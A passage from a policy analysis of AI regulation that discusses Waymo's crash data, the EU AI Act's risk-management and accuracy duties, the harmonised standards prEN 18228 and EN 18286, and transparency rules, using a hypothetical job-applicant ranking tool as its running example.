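*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction. Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering active construction zones. By the summer, the company already knew about this kind of failure, so the surprise was that it recurred after the correction. Waymo evidently did not know how often the corrected system would still fail, which is uncertainty rather than ignorance.

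Updates make this kind of surprise hard to avoid. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo accepts that its figures mostly pool all its releases, and reasonably explains that splitting the miles by release would make each group too small for firm conclusions.

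Suppose that one release drives 10 million miles before the next replaces it. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have about 7 injury crashes, though chance would usually put the number anywhere between 2 and 12. If a bad update doubled the rate, the usual range would be 7 to 21. A release with 10 injury crashes could therefore easily be either normal or dangerous, and it might be replaced before it had driven enough miles for the company to tell which.

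Waymo tests each new version against acceptance criteria before release, rather than relying on mileage alone, and then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This approach is reasonable, and the record on surface streets supports it. But the record is evidence about the process as a whole, and a process that usually produces safe releases can still produce an unsafe one, such as a version that drives into a construction site.

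The ban may have been excessive. If passengers switch to human-driven cars, and human drivers are as much worse than Waymo on freeways as they are on surface streets, the ban may cause more injuries than it prevents, but nobody has the freeway data to show this. The regulator's decision followed the evidence fairly closely, since it let Waymo keep driving on surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week.

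### Where testing works well

A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. If the ranking tool mixes up two applicants once, the company knows that mix-ups happen, even without independent trials or a representative sample. It can look for the cause and rerun the same case after each update. Testers who look for unusual cases can therefore be more useful than a large random sample, even though their results don't give a failure rate.

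Testing can also rule out frequent failures quickly. If the two conditions hold, 30 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above about 10%, and 300 are enough to rule out a rate above about 1%. An afternoon of testing can therefore provide a lot of information about a tool that nobody has tested before.

The company learns more from the same effort if it chooses trials to look for a particular harm, such as low scores for people with a rare disability. A random sample would include very few of these people, but with 300 applications from them, the company could rule out a failure rate above 1% for that group. Finding that many applications may be difficult, but this is a practical problem with a known solution.

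With enough data from real use, a company can also find out where its system is weakest. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes, whoever was at fault, made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

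## Risk mitigation and acceptable risk

If tests show that the software company's ranking tool leaves qualified people with disabilities off the shortlist slightly more often than others, the company still has to decide whether to change the tool, warn employers or accept the difference. Article 9 of the AI Act sets out how it must choose.

### The steps of Article 9

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, describes a process that the company must repeat throughout the tool's life. It comes down to five steps:

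1. Identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as recruiters opening only the top ten applications when the instructions tell them to read more.
3. Evaluate "other risks possibly arising", using data from monitoring after sale.
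4. Take "appropriate and targeted" measures.
5. Make sure that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these measures, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the tool as a whole.

Article 9 does not specify who makes the judgement in the last step. In practice, it is the provider.

The company must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, such as having a recruiter review low-ranked applications. It then gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It has to consider how much deployers are likely to know. A shop manager hiring shelf-stackers, for example, may know little about statistics. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18. Many applicants for shop jobs are 16 or 17 and have almost no work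 history for the tool to score.

### What the wording leaves out

The Act does not define when a risk is reasonably foreseeable, and what a company can foresee depends on how hard it looks. A company that spends an afternoon listing risks will foresee fewer of them than one that spends a month interviewing rejected applicants. The word "reasonably" presumably requires more than an afternoon's work, but it is unclear how much more.

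An economist might tell the company to keep looking until another week of work would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. This is workable for dropped CV pages, because the company can guess how many more errors it would find. It is much less useful for harms that nobody has thought of, because the company can't estimate what it would find.

People also tend to overestimate how predictable an event was after it happens (hindsight bias). A company that may later have to defend its list of risks therefore has good reason to record what it considered and why. Under Recital 65, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*, providers should justify and document their significant decisions.

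Article 9(3) limits the risks covered by the article to "only those which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or development, or through "adequate technical information". Some limit makes sense, because a software company cannot fix the whole labour market. But on a literal reading, a risk that the company cannot reasonably reduce falls outside Article 9 entirely, including the final judgement about acceptability.

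For example, the same people might get low scores at every supermarket in a city. The company may find no reasonable design change that would prevent this, because the harm depends on how many employers buy the tool. It could then leave this risk out of its assessment, however severe. That seems wrong, because a severe risk that nobody can reduce may be a good reason not to sell the tool.

On a less literal reading, a warning to employers might count as technical information, and few risks would then be excluded completely. The company must still judge the tool's "overall residual risk". National authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, though they would first have to find out about it.

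Another gap in the drafting is that Article 9 ties the measures in step 4 to the risks identified in step 1. The company could therefore argue that it must evaluate a risk discovered after sale but need not act on it. This would be hard to defend, because the duty to reduce risks through design covers all the risks the company has identified and evaluated.

### A standard without a threshold

Article 9 gives no figure for acceptable risk. The draft European standard that supports it, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable ...", according to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

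The provider's management first sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then writes criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, makes a plan, and keeps its records in a risk management file. It analyses the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could lead to harm. It estimates and evaluates each risk, tests the system, adds controls and checks that they work. It then evaluates the residual risks individually and together. After sale, it collects and reviews information and acts on it where necessary.

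The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date, eight months before the high-risk duties start to apply to ranking tools. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's national standards body took comments on a German and English version until 11 November. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains a temporary measure under which an AI standard can skip the usual final vote if the comment stage goes well. The comments are then held for the next version, so the May text may be close to what providers will use.

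### Where value judgements enter

When the software company applies the draft to its tool, it has to decide what matters at almost every step, as well as finding out what is true:

| Step | What the company might do | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Decide that qualified applicants with a long gap in work through illness may miss the shortlist at most 1.25 times as often as others | How large a difference to tolerate |
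| Identify hazards | Discover that the tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history | Which groups to check, and who counts as qualified |
| Estimate the risk | Count how often these applicants miss the shortlist, and rate the severity as moderate | How bad it is to lose the chance of a shop job |
| Control the risk | Remove employment dates from applications | Whether worse results for other applicants are a fair price |
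| Judge the overall risk | Compare the remaining bias with the loss of privacy from collecting health data to check for it | How much privacy a fairer ranking is worth |
| Monitor after sale | Change the tool if enough applicants complain | How many complaints are enough |

The choice of criterion can determine whether a tool passes. Suppose the tool leaves 12% of qualified applicants with an illness gap off the shortlist, compared with 8% of other qualified applicants. The first group is left off 1.5 times as often, so the tool fails the criterion in the table. If the company had allowed a difference of up to five percentage points, the same tool would have passed.

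Removing the employment dates brings both rates to 9%. This helps people with a gap, but the tool loses useful information and does worse for everyone else. If 1,000 qualified applicants have a gap and 20,000 do not, 30 more people with a gap make the shortlist and 200 more people without one miss it. A company that wanted to leave the fewest qualified people off the shortlist would keep the dates.

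All three criteria are objective in the sense that two people applying any one of them to the same data will get the same answer. The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can support the 12% and 8% figures, but cannot show that the difference between them is tolerable.

The company also decides how many people to test, and a smaller test is less likely to reveal a difference that it would have to fix. If only 30 people in the test have an illness gap, the company should expect three or four of them to miss the shortlist at a rate of 12%, and two or three at 8%. It would need several hundred such people to tell the two rates apart reliably. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) count sample size among the choices that determine how much risk remains.

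European trade unions have contributed to the draft, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, so workers' representatives have had some influence. But nobody outside the software company has to approve its criteria before the ranking tool goes on sale.

### How much mitigation is enough

The company also needs to know when it can stop reducing a risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because a provider can always take one more measure.

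Their evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010, the Commission objected to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, because it let manufacturers consider costs. The standard's publisher, working with the Commission, then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. These reports come from people with an interest in workable rules for industry, but they suggest that the strict rule made some companies less open about considering costs and did not stop them from doing so.

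Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it and any loss of usefulness. Very low speed limits, for example, would prevent many road deaths but make cars much less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggested a stricter version called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, a provider can generally leave out a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

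These tests can lead to different decisions. Suppose the software company could prevent 50 unfair rejections by spending €200,000 on better training data, and that each rejection does €2,000 of harm. The benefit is €100,000, so a simple cost–benefit test would not require the measure. ALARP probably would, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. On the Commission's strict reading of "as far as possible", the company would have to take the measure even if it cost €20 million.

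The final text is a compromise. The legislators replaced "as far as possible" with the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible", and took the limit in Article 9(3) from the Council. They did not adopt the Council's proposal to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded many rare but serious harms. They also left three of the Parliament's proposals out of Article 9: that the judgement of acceptability be reasonable, that providers weigh measures against the system's benefits, and that they involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The last of these appears in Recital 65, which helps to interpret the article but creates no duty of its own.

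Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted flexibility for providers to come with outside involvement. They recognised that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, and wanted regulators and affected groups to help decide which risks were acceptable. Providers got much of the flexibility, but Article 9 gives outsiders no part in that decision.

In *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads the final text as a form of ALARP. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate, and should be able to explain why it stopped. Teichmann also expects the acceptable level of risk to fall as methods improve. If nobody can remove a certain bias today but someone finds a way in three years, providers would then have to use it.

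This is a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the text does not clearly require it. The article never mentions cost, and "technically feasible" seems to refer to engineering rather than expense. The acceptable level of risk will not necessarily fall either, because the draft standard links the state of the art to what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", and practice can get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept to keep up with OpenAI.

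ALARP also depends on an estimate of the risk. System B's probability of failure could be anywhere between 0.01% and 10%, so a measure that halves it would prevent a thousand times as much harm at the top of the range as at the bottom. Its provider could honestly judge the cost of the same measure to be well justified or grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Whether a violated right can be a quantity

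In the cost–benefit example, an unfair rejection counted as €2,000 of harm. Lost wages might justify a figure like this, but discrimination also violates a right, and it is much less clear how to value that violation in euros.

In occupational safety, regulators can use studies of how much of a chemical a worker can breathe before it causes harm. Orwat and colleagues point out that research of this kind cannot supply a threshold for rights violations. It may show why a tool discriminates, but not how much discrimination people should accept. They also object to tolerating any fixed percentage of violations, because this would imply that the people affected do not have equal moral worth.

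This second objection goes too far if it rules out every error rate. Human recruiters discriminate too, and a company that counts how often its tool discriminates does not approve of it by counting, just as a hospital that counts infections does not approve of them. Counting may be the only way to discover the problem. A person who suffers unlawful discrimination can still bring a claim, even if the number of such cases was within the company's limit. A risk that is acceptable under Article 9 is acceptable for selling the tool, but individual results may still be unlawful. The supermarket chain could be sued even though the tool it relied on met all the requirements.

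Orwat and colleagues have a stronger argument about who should decide. When a law restricts a fundamental right, courts ask whether the restriction serves the public interest, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the restriction is proportionate. Under Article 9, the software company has to balance similar interests, but its own profits are among them. The company is also unlikely to conclude that employers should not use software at all to rank applicants.

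Another objection, from the sociology of risk, is that rights are both the rule for judging harm and the thing that may be harmed. Scientists can estimate how many workers a chemical will make ill before anyone decides whether that number is tolerable, but estimating harm to a right requires making part of that decision first. EU law allows a hiring practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If the supermarket chain can justify using employment dates, the difference between 12% and 8% may involve no unlawful discrimination; otherwise, it amounts to about 40 people in every 1,000 with an illness gap. The company therefore cannot estimate the probability of a violation without first judging what is justified, which is very close to judging what is acceptable.

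The standard's drafters seem aware of the problem. An annex, whose headings appear in DIN's edition, covers who has a legal duty to respect a right, how strong the right is, and how to assess the extent of an interference. But this annex is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without applying the annex.

Almada and Petit worry in *The EU AI Act* that a law combining product safety with fundamental rights may provide too little of both. A defender could answer that Article 9 was never meant to serve as a constitution. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

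### The comparison with medical devices

Medical devices are the best precedent for letting providers set their own criteria. A faulty device can kill someone, yet manufacturers have long decided for themselves which risks are acceptable. The draft prEN 18228 takes its sentence about objective criteria almost word for word from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, along with its definition of a risk management file.

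Manufacturers have this freedom because a single limit for all devices would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A rate of false alarms that is tolerable in a cancer test may be intolerable in a device that gives electric shocks to the heart. AI systems vary even more. Orwat and colleagues note that doctors usually worry most about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry most about convicting an innocent person. They regret that the EU did not set acceptable levels of risk centrally, but their example suggests the EU would have needed a different level for each use.

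Regulators can set a level for one use, though. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. They would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule is crude and doesn't determine whether the difference is justified, but the agencies set the number rather than leaving it to employers.

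The comparison with medical devices is weaker when it comes to who benefits. Device law requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, and the patient who bears the risk of a pacemaker also gets most of the benefit. With the ranking tool, applicants bear the risk while the employer saves time. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the AI Act for lacking a risk–benefit analysis. But adding one might not help applicants, because a company could use the employer's time savings to justify a higher risk to applicants.

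Medical devices also get more outside scrutiny. For most devices that could cause serious harm, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's work, including its clinical evidence, before sale. AI that reads X-rays will usually go through this review, unlike the ranking tool, so the medical device precedent is fairly convincing for X-ray AI.

When a pacemaker fails, the patient or a doctor will often notice, and the manufacturer may learn that it accepted too much risk. A job applicant left off a shortlist because illness caused a gap in their work history will probably never know why. If the software company has set its limit for acceptable risk too high, it may receive no complaints that would lead it to reconsider.

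## Technical standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the ranking tool to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The software company could work out for itself what this means and hope the authorities agree. Most companies would rather follow a technical standard, a document in which a committee of experts sets out how to make, test or manage something.

### Making "appropriate accuracy" checkable

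Suppose the company tests its tool on 1,000 old applications, 100 of which experienced recruiters have judged to be from qualified people. The tool shortlists 150 people, including 80 of the qualified ones. It has missed 20 qualified people and shortlisted 70 unqualified ones, so it was right about 910 of the 1,000, or 91%. A tool that shortlisted nobody would have been right 90% of the time. If the company instead measures the share of qualified people that each tool finds, its own tool scores 80% and the other scores zero.

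A standard for accuracy therefore has to specify the measure and how to account for chance. Suppose it required a tool to find at least 75% of qualified applicants. The company's tool found 80 out of 100, but in such a small test its true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%. The tool passes if only the measured score has to reach 75%, but fails if the whole range has to be above 75%. To meet the stricter requirement with the same 80% score, the company would need to test the tool on about 300 qualified applicants. Once a standard settles such details, two inspectors who test the same tool should usually reach the same verdict.

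Both inspectors could still be wrong about the tool. Its score depends on the recruiters' judgement of who was qualified. If the recruiters undervalued people who had been ill, a tool that copied their mistake would score higher than one that corrected it.

### From request to presumption

The company can use any standard it likes, but only a harmonised standard has a special effect in EU law. Since 1985, the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to these standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how a standard acquires this effect:

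1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend its meetings and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for public comment. Their members then normally vote on the final text.
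4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a provider that meets the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A provider may still comply in another way, but it has to persuade the authorities that its way is good enough.

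This gives a private committee a lot of influence over what "appropriate" means in practice. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, but it says it cannot interfere in the technical content of one that meets the legal conditions. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

CEN and CENELEC also have members from outside the EU. The 34 countries listed in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, so their national bodies help to write documents that have legal effect in the EU.

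### Results, methods and procedures

A standard can fix the result that a system must achieve, the method for testing it, or only the procedure that the company must follow. These help with different gaps in knowledge:

| What the standard fixes | Example for the ranking tool | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| A result | The tool must find at least 75% of qualified applicants | Ambiguity, because every company has to use the same limit |
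| A test method | Test the tool on at least 300 qualified applicants from the past year and report the range of plausible rates | Uncertainty, because the test puts a number on a known harm |
| A procedure | A named manager must approve every test plan and review complaints each month | Some ignorance, because staff are more likely to notice a harm that nobody expected |

A required result settles a dispute for legal purposes only. People who thought 75% was too low will still think so. A required result is also of little use without a test method, so toy standards specify both.

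A test method can be useful even without a limit that results must meet. If every seller of ranking tools had to run the same test, the supermarket chain could compare their results before buying. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for this kind of purpose. But tests do little about ignorance, or about how recruiters will use the scores.

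Procedures are the easiest standards to write but the hardest to judge. A monthly review of complaints may reveal a harm that no test was designed to detect, or it may become a formality that produces the same minutes each month.

The Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards favours results and test methods. Tests should be reproducible, a standard's text should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources.

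### What a standard takes for granted

A test result is useful only while the tool stays roughly the same. The software company may update its tool every month, and if the tool runs on another company's language model, its behaviour may change even without an update from the software company. A standard can require a new test after each change, but finding 300 qualified applicants every time would be expensive, so someone has to decide which changes are too small to need a new test.

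A committee also needs an agreed measure. Desai and colleagues found that different tests of bias often rank the same models differently. If JTC 21 chose one of these tests for a standard, its choice would partly determine which companies' tools passed.

The committee must also know the state of the art. It can write a good test into a standard if one already exists, but if nobody can reliably test how a ranking tool treats people with rare disabilities, further discussion will not produce a method. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, six months after the public release of ChatGPT, so the committee had to write standards for a technology that was changing quickly.

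Finally, general standards rely on knowledge carrying over from one use to another. As with medical devices, no single limit would suit every use, so a committee writing one standard for all high-risk systems has to omit the limit or let each provider choose it. Procedures carry over more easily, because any company can appoint a manager and keep records. General AI standards would therefore probably contain many procedural requirements even if the science of testing were mature.

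### The missed deadlines

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems more than a year before the Act was final and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that too. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

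The duties for listed uses, such as applicant ranking, were due to start that August. Companies could have complied without standards, which are voluntary. But a company that had paid for one kind of test might have had to pay for another when a standard appeared.

The European Commission's proposal to amend the Act would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Companies would not have had to guess how to comply, but a late standards committee could have delayed the law. The legislators instead set later, fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing.

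The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its second recital lists the delayed standards among the reasons compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the regulation's adoption date, but this must be a mistake, because the Parliament's resolution on the proposal, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is from 16 June, and the Official Journal dates the final regulation 8 July.

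If the standards remain late or turn out to be poor, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

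### What EN 18286 covers

The first standard supporting the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This was nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request. A week later, the Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were still under development.

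EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft that CEN put out for comment has clauses on staff competence, data, suppliers, testing, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. In the draft's introduction, "quality" means compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers.

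An inspector could use such a standard to check that the software company planned its accuracy test, gave the job to someone competent and dealt with the results, but not to decide whether finding 80% of qualified applicants is good enough. The presumption of conformity does not resolve this either, because it extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. The company could meet EN 18286 in full and still sell a tool that is too inaccurate for Article 15.

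The definition of quality also makes EN 18286 dependent on standards that do not exist yet. If quality means meeting the Act's other requirements, the company needs to know what meeting them involves. For now, the company can use EN 18286 to organise its work on accuracy, but there is no harmonised standard for accuracy itself.

A company's good organisation is still some evidence of how its system will behave, because a company that tests every release and reads its complaints is more likely to catch a bad release than one that does neither. Waymo can support a claim like this with its crash record, but a company that has just adopted EN 18286 has no such record, so the supermarket chain should not treat conformity with the standard as a substitute for the tool's test results.

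Article 17 requires a company to organise itself in a certain way, so it would be unfair to blame the drafters for writing about procedure. According to its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on products, but its decision to publish the reference anyway seems reasonable.

### Why the standards are late

Much of the delay has ordinary causes. JTC 21 began work on the request while the Act was still a draft, and the final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline. The committee's members, who come from many countries and organisations, also have to reach consensus.

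It also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. The Commission concluded that this standard differed from the Act in its objective and its definition of risk. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, a lawsuit from a rejected applicant is a risk to the software company, whereas the Act is concerned with the harm to the applicant. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024, a year after the request, that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act.

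The evidence that immature science caused the delay is mixed. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The problems with detail may mean that nobody knew a reliable test, but they could equally mean that the committee was running late. The others look like ordinary drafting problems. The first standard to appear, on quality management, needed no new way of measuring AI, which may suggest that immature science delayed the rest. But it could also have come first because it had well-established models to copy. The draft includes a table matching its clauses to ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management.

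Disputes about values are harder to detect, because the committee's discussions are confidential. The draft of EN 18286 puts its guidance on consulting people about fundamental rights in an optional annex. The draft standard on risk management lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. Experts might settle on texts like these because they could not agree, or because they all thought providers should make such decisions.

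The changing law and ordinary slowness are probably enough to explain the first missed deadline, but they less convincingly explain a delay that has continued for more than two years since the Act was final. The remaining standards should provide better evidence of the cause. If JTC 21 mainly needed time, the finished texts should contain the measures and test methods that the early drafts lacked. If the experts do not know how to test for a harm, or can't agree on a limit, the finished texts will mostly contain more procedures.

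### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The Commission replied by citing a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

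Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. The survey results are on an internal platform, and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for the work can attend far more meetings than a volunteer.

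Other interests do have a real part in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The EU helps fund their participation with grants that range from an average of €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The grants cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make participation difficult.

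The Commission defends a central role for industry because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a fair argument about test methods, since engineers know which tests are practical, but engineers have no special authority to decide how many qualified people a tool may miss. Rejected applicants and disability organisations may also know about harms that engineers have never considered, so excluding them can leave the people writing the standards unaware of those harms, as well as bias the choice of limits.

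People outside the committee have trouble following its work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who contributed information in a meeting, unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent. This may help experts speak freely, but it makes it harder to tell whose interests shaped a text.

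When asked about this secrecy, the European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest required access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. But the Commission later argued to the Ombudsman that the working documents should stay private, because a draft is not yet part of EU law and disclosing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the time a standard becomes part of the law, however, the committee has already made its choices. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they do not see the arguments that led to it.

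The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked in April for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions, which her office publicised two days after the decision in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

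### The case for procedures

ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped write EN 18286, defends the standard in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) because it turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". ANEC has no obvious reason to want weak rules for companies, so its support is some evidence that the standard is not weak.

There is also a good argument against fixing required results too early. If a standard required a certain score on a named bias test, companies would train their tools to pass it, and the score would gradually become less informative. The presumption of conformity would make this worse, because an authority would have to rebut that presumption before acting against a tool that passed. A standard could instead require companies to test each release on new applications, investigate large differences between groups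 and record who approved the release. These duties can remain useful after the technology has changed.

Standards bodies can also revise a standard without waiting for new legislation. EN 18286 took a year to go from public draft to the Official Journal, which is quick for a law but slow for software that changes every month. Someone also has to discover that the standard is failing. Until the Commission withdraws or replaces the reference, companies that follow the old text keep the presumption of conformity.

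This defence works best for harms that are hard to predict or measure. It is much weaker for failures that a company can count, such as lost CV pages or scores attached to the wrong applicant. A committee could standardise the test for these failures and probably set a limit too. Where experts agree on a measure but not a limit, it could still standardise the test and require companies to give buyers the results.

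## Transparency and incident reporting

If every seller of ranking tools had to publish the result of the same test, the supermarket chain would learn how well each tool did on old applications. It would not learn how a tool scored a particular applicant this morning, or which groups of people the seller never tested. People call all of this "transparency", but the AI Act covers some of it much better than the rest:

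| What someone can reveal | Main duties in the AI Act | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | Notices and labels (Article 50), notices to workers and applicants (Article 26) | The public, workers, applicants |
| How the provider built and tested the system | Technical documentation (Article 11), instructions for use (Article 13) | Authorities, deployers |
| What the system did | Logs (Article 12), monitoring after sale (Article 72), serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider, deployer, authorities |
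| What the provider does not know about the system | No separate duty | Deployers, if the provider volunteers it |

### Notices to the public

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to make sure people know they are interacting with AI applies only to providers of systems that are designed for a genuine two-way exchange and communicate with people directly. This duty does not cover the ranking tool, which works in the background and gives its scores to the recruiter. The article's other duties do not cover it either, because they concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and AI-generated content. If the tool also had a chatbot, Article 50 would normally require a notice to applicants about the chatbot but not about the ranking.

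Article 26 fills this gap by requiring the supermarket chain to tell applicants about the tool, but only from December 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Until December 2027, applicants depend mainly on data-protection law for any information.

A notice is sometimes enough, as with a deepfake, where viewers mainly need to know that the video is fake. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the tool's assessment of her was fair. A notice can't establish that, but it gives her a reason to ask.

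### An accuracy of 90%

The authorities can demand the technical documentation, but the supermarket chain will normally see only the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the tool's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. They must also state how the tool performs for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

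These duties assume that a better-informed deployer or authority can predict how a system will behave and correct it when it goes wrong. Suppose the instructions list the ranking tool's accuracy as 90%, which the company measured on 1,000 old applications. Only 20 of these came from people with foreign diplomas. The tool made 100 mistakes, so its accuracy would be 90% whether it was wrong about all 20 of these people or right about all of them.

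The chain now opens a shop in a district where half the applicants have foreign diplomas. If the tool was wrong about all 20 and continues to be, its accuracy there will be about 46%. If it was right about all 20 and continues to be, its accuracy will be about 95%. The instructions are correct in both cases, but a recruiter who reads them carefully still doesn't know which accuracy to expect.

A separate accuracy figure for this group would help, even if it was rough. If the tool was right about 18 of the 20 people, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The company might decide that a figure this rough is not "appropriate" to publish. But if it published the figure with the number of people it was based on, the recruiter would know to read these applications herself.

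The chain also has to be able to act on the information. It can't retrain the tool, but it can read some applications by hand, override scores, complain to the provider or stop using the tool. A recruiter who has been warned that the tool underrates foreign diplomas knows which applications to read, whereas an overall accuracy figure is mostly useful before the chain has chosen a tool. An authority has more power because it can demand documents and order changes, but the documents won't contain a comparison between groups if the company never made one.

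### The choices behind a result

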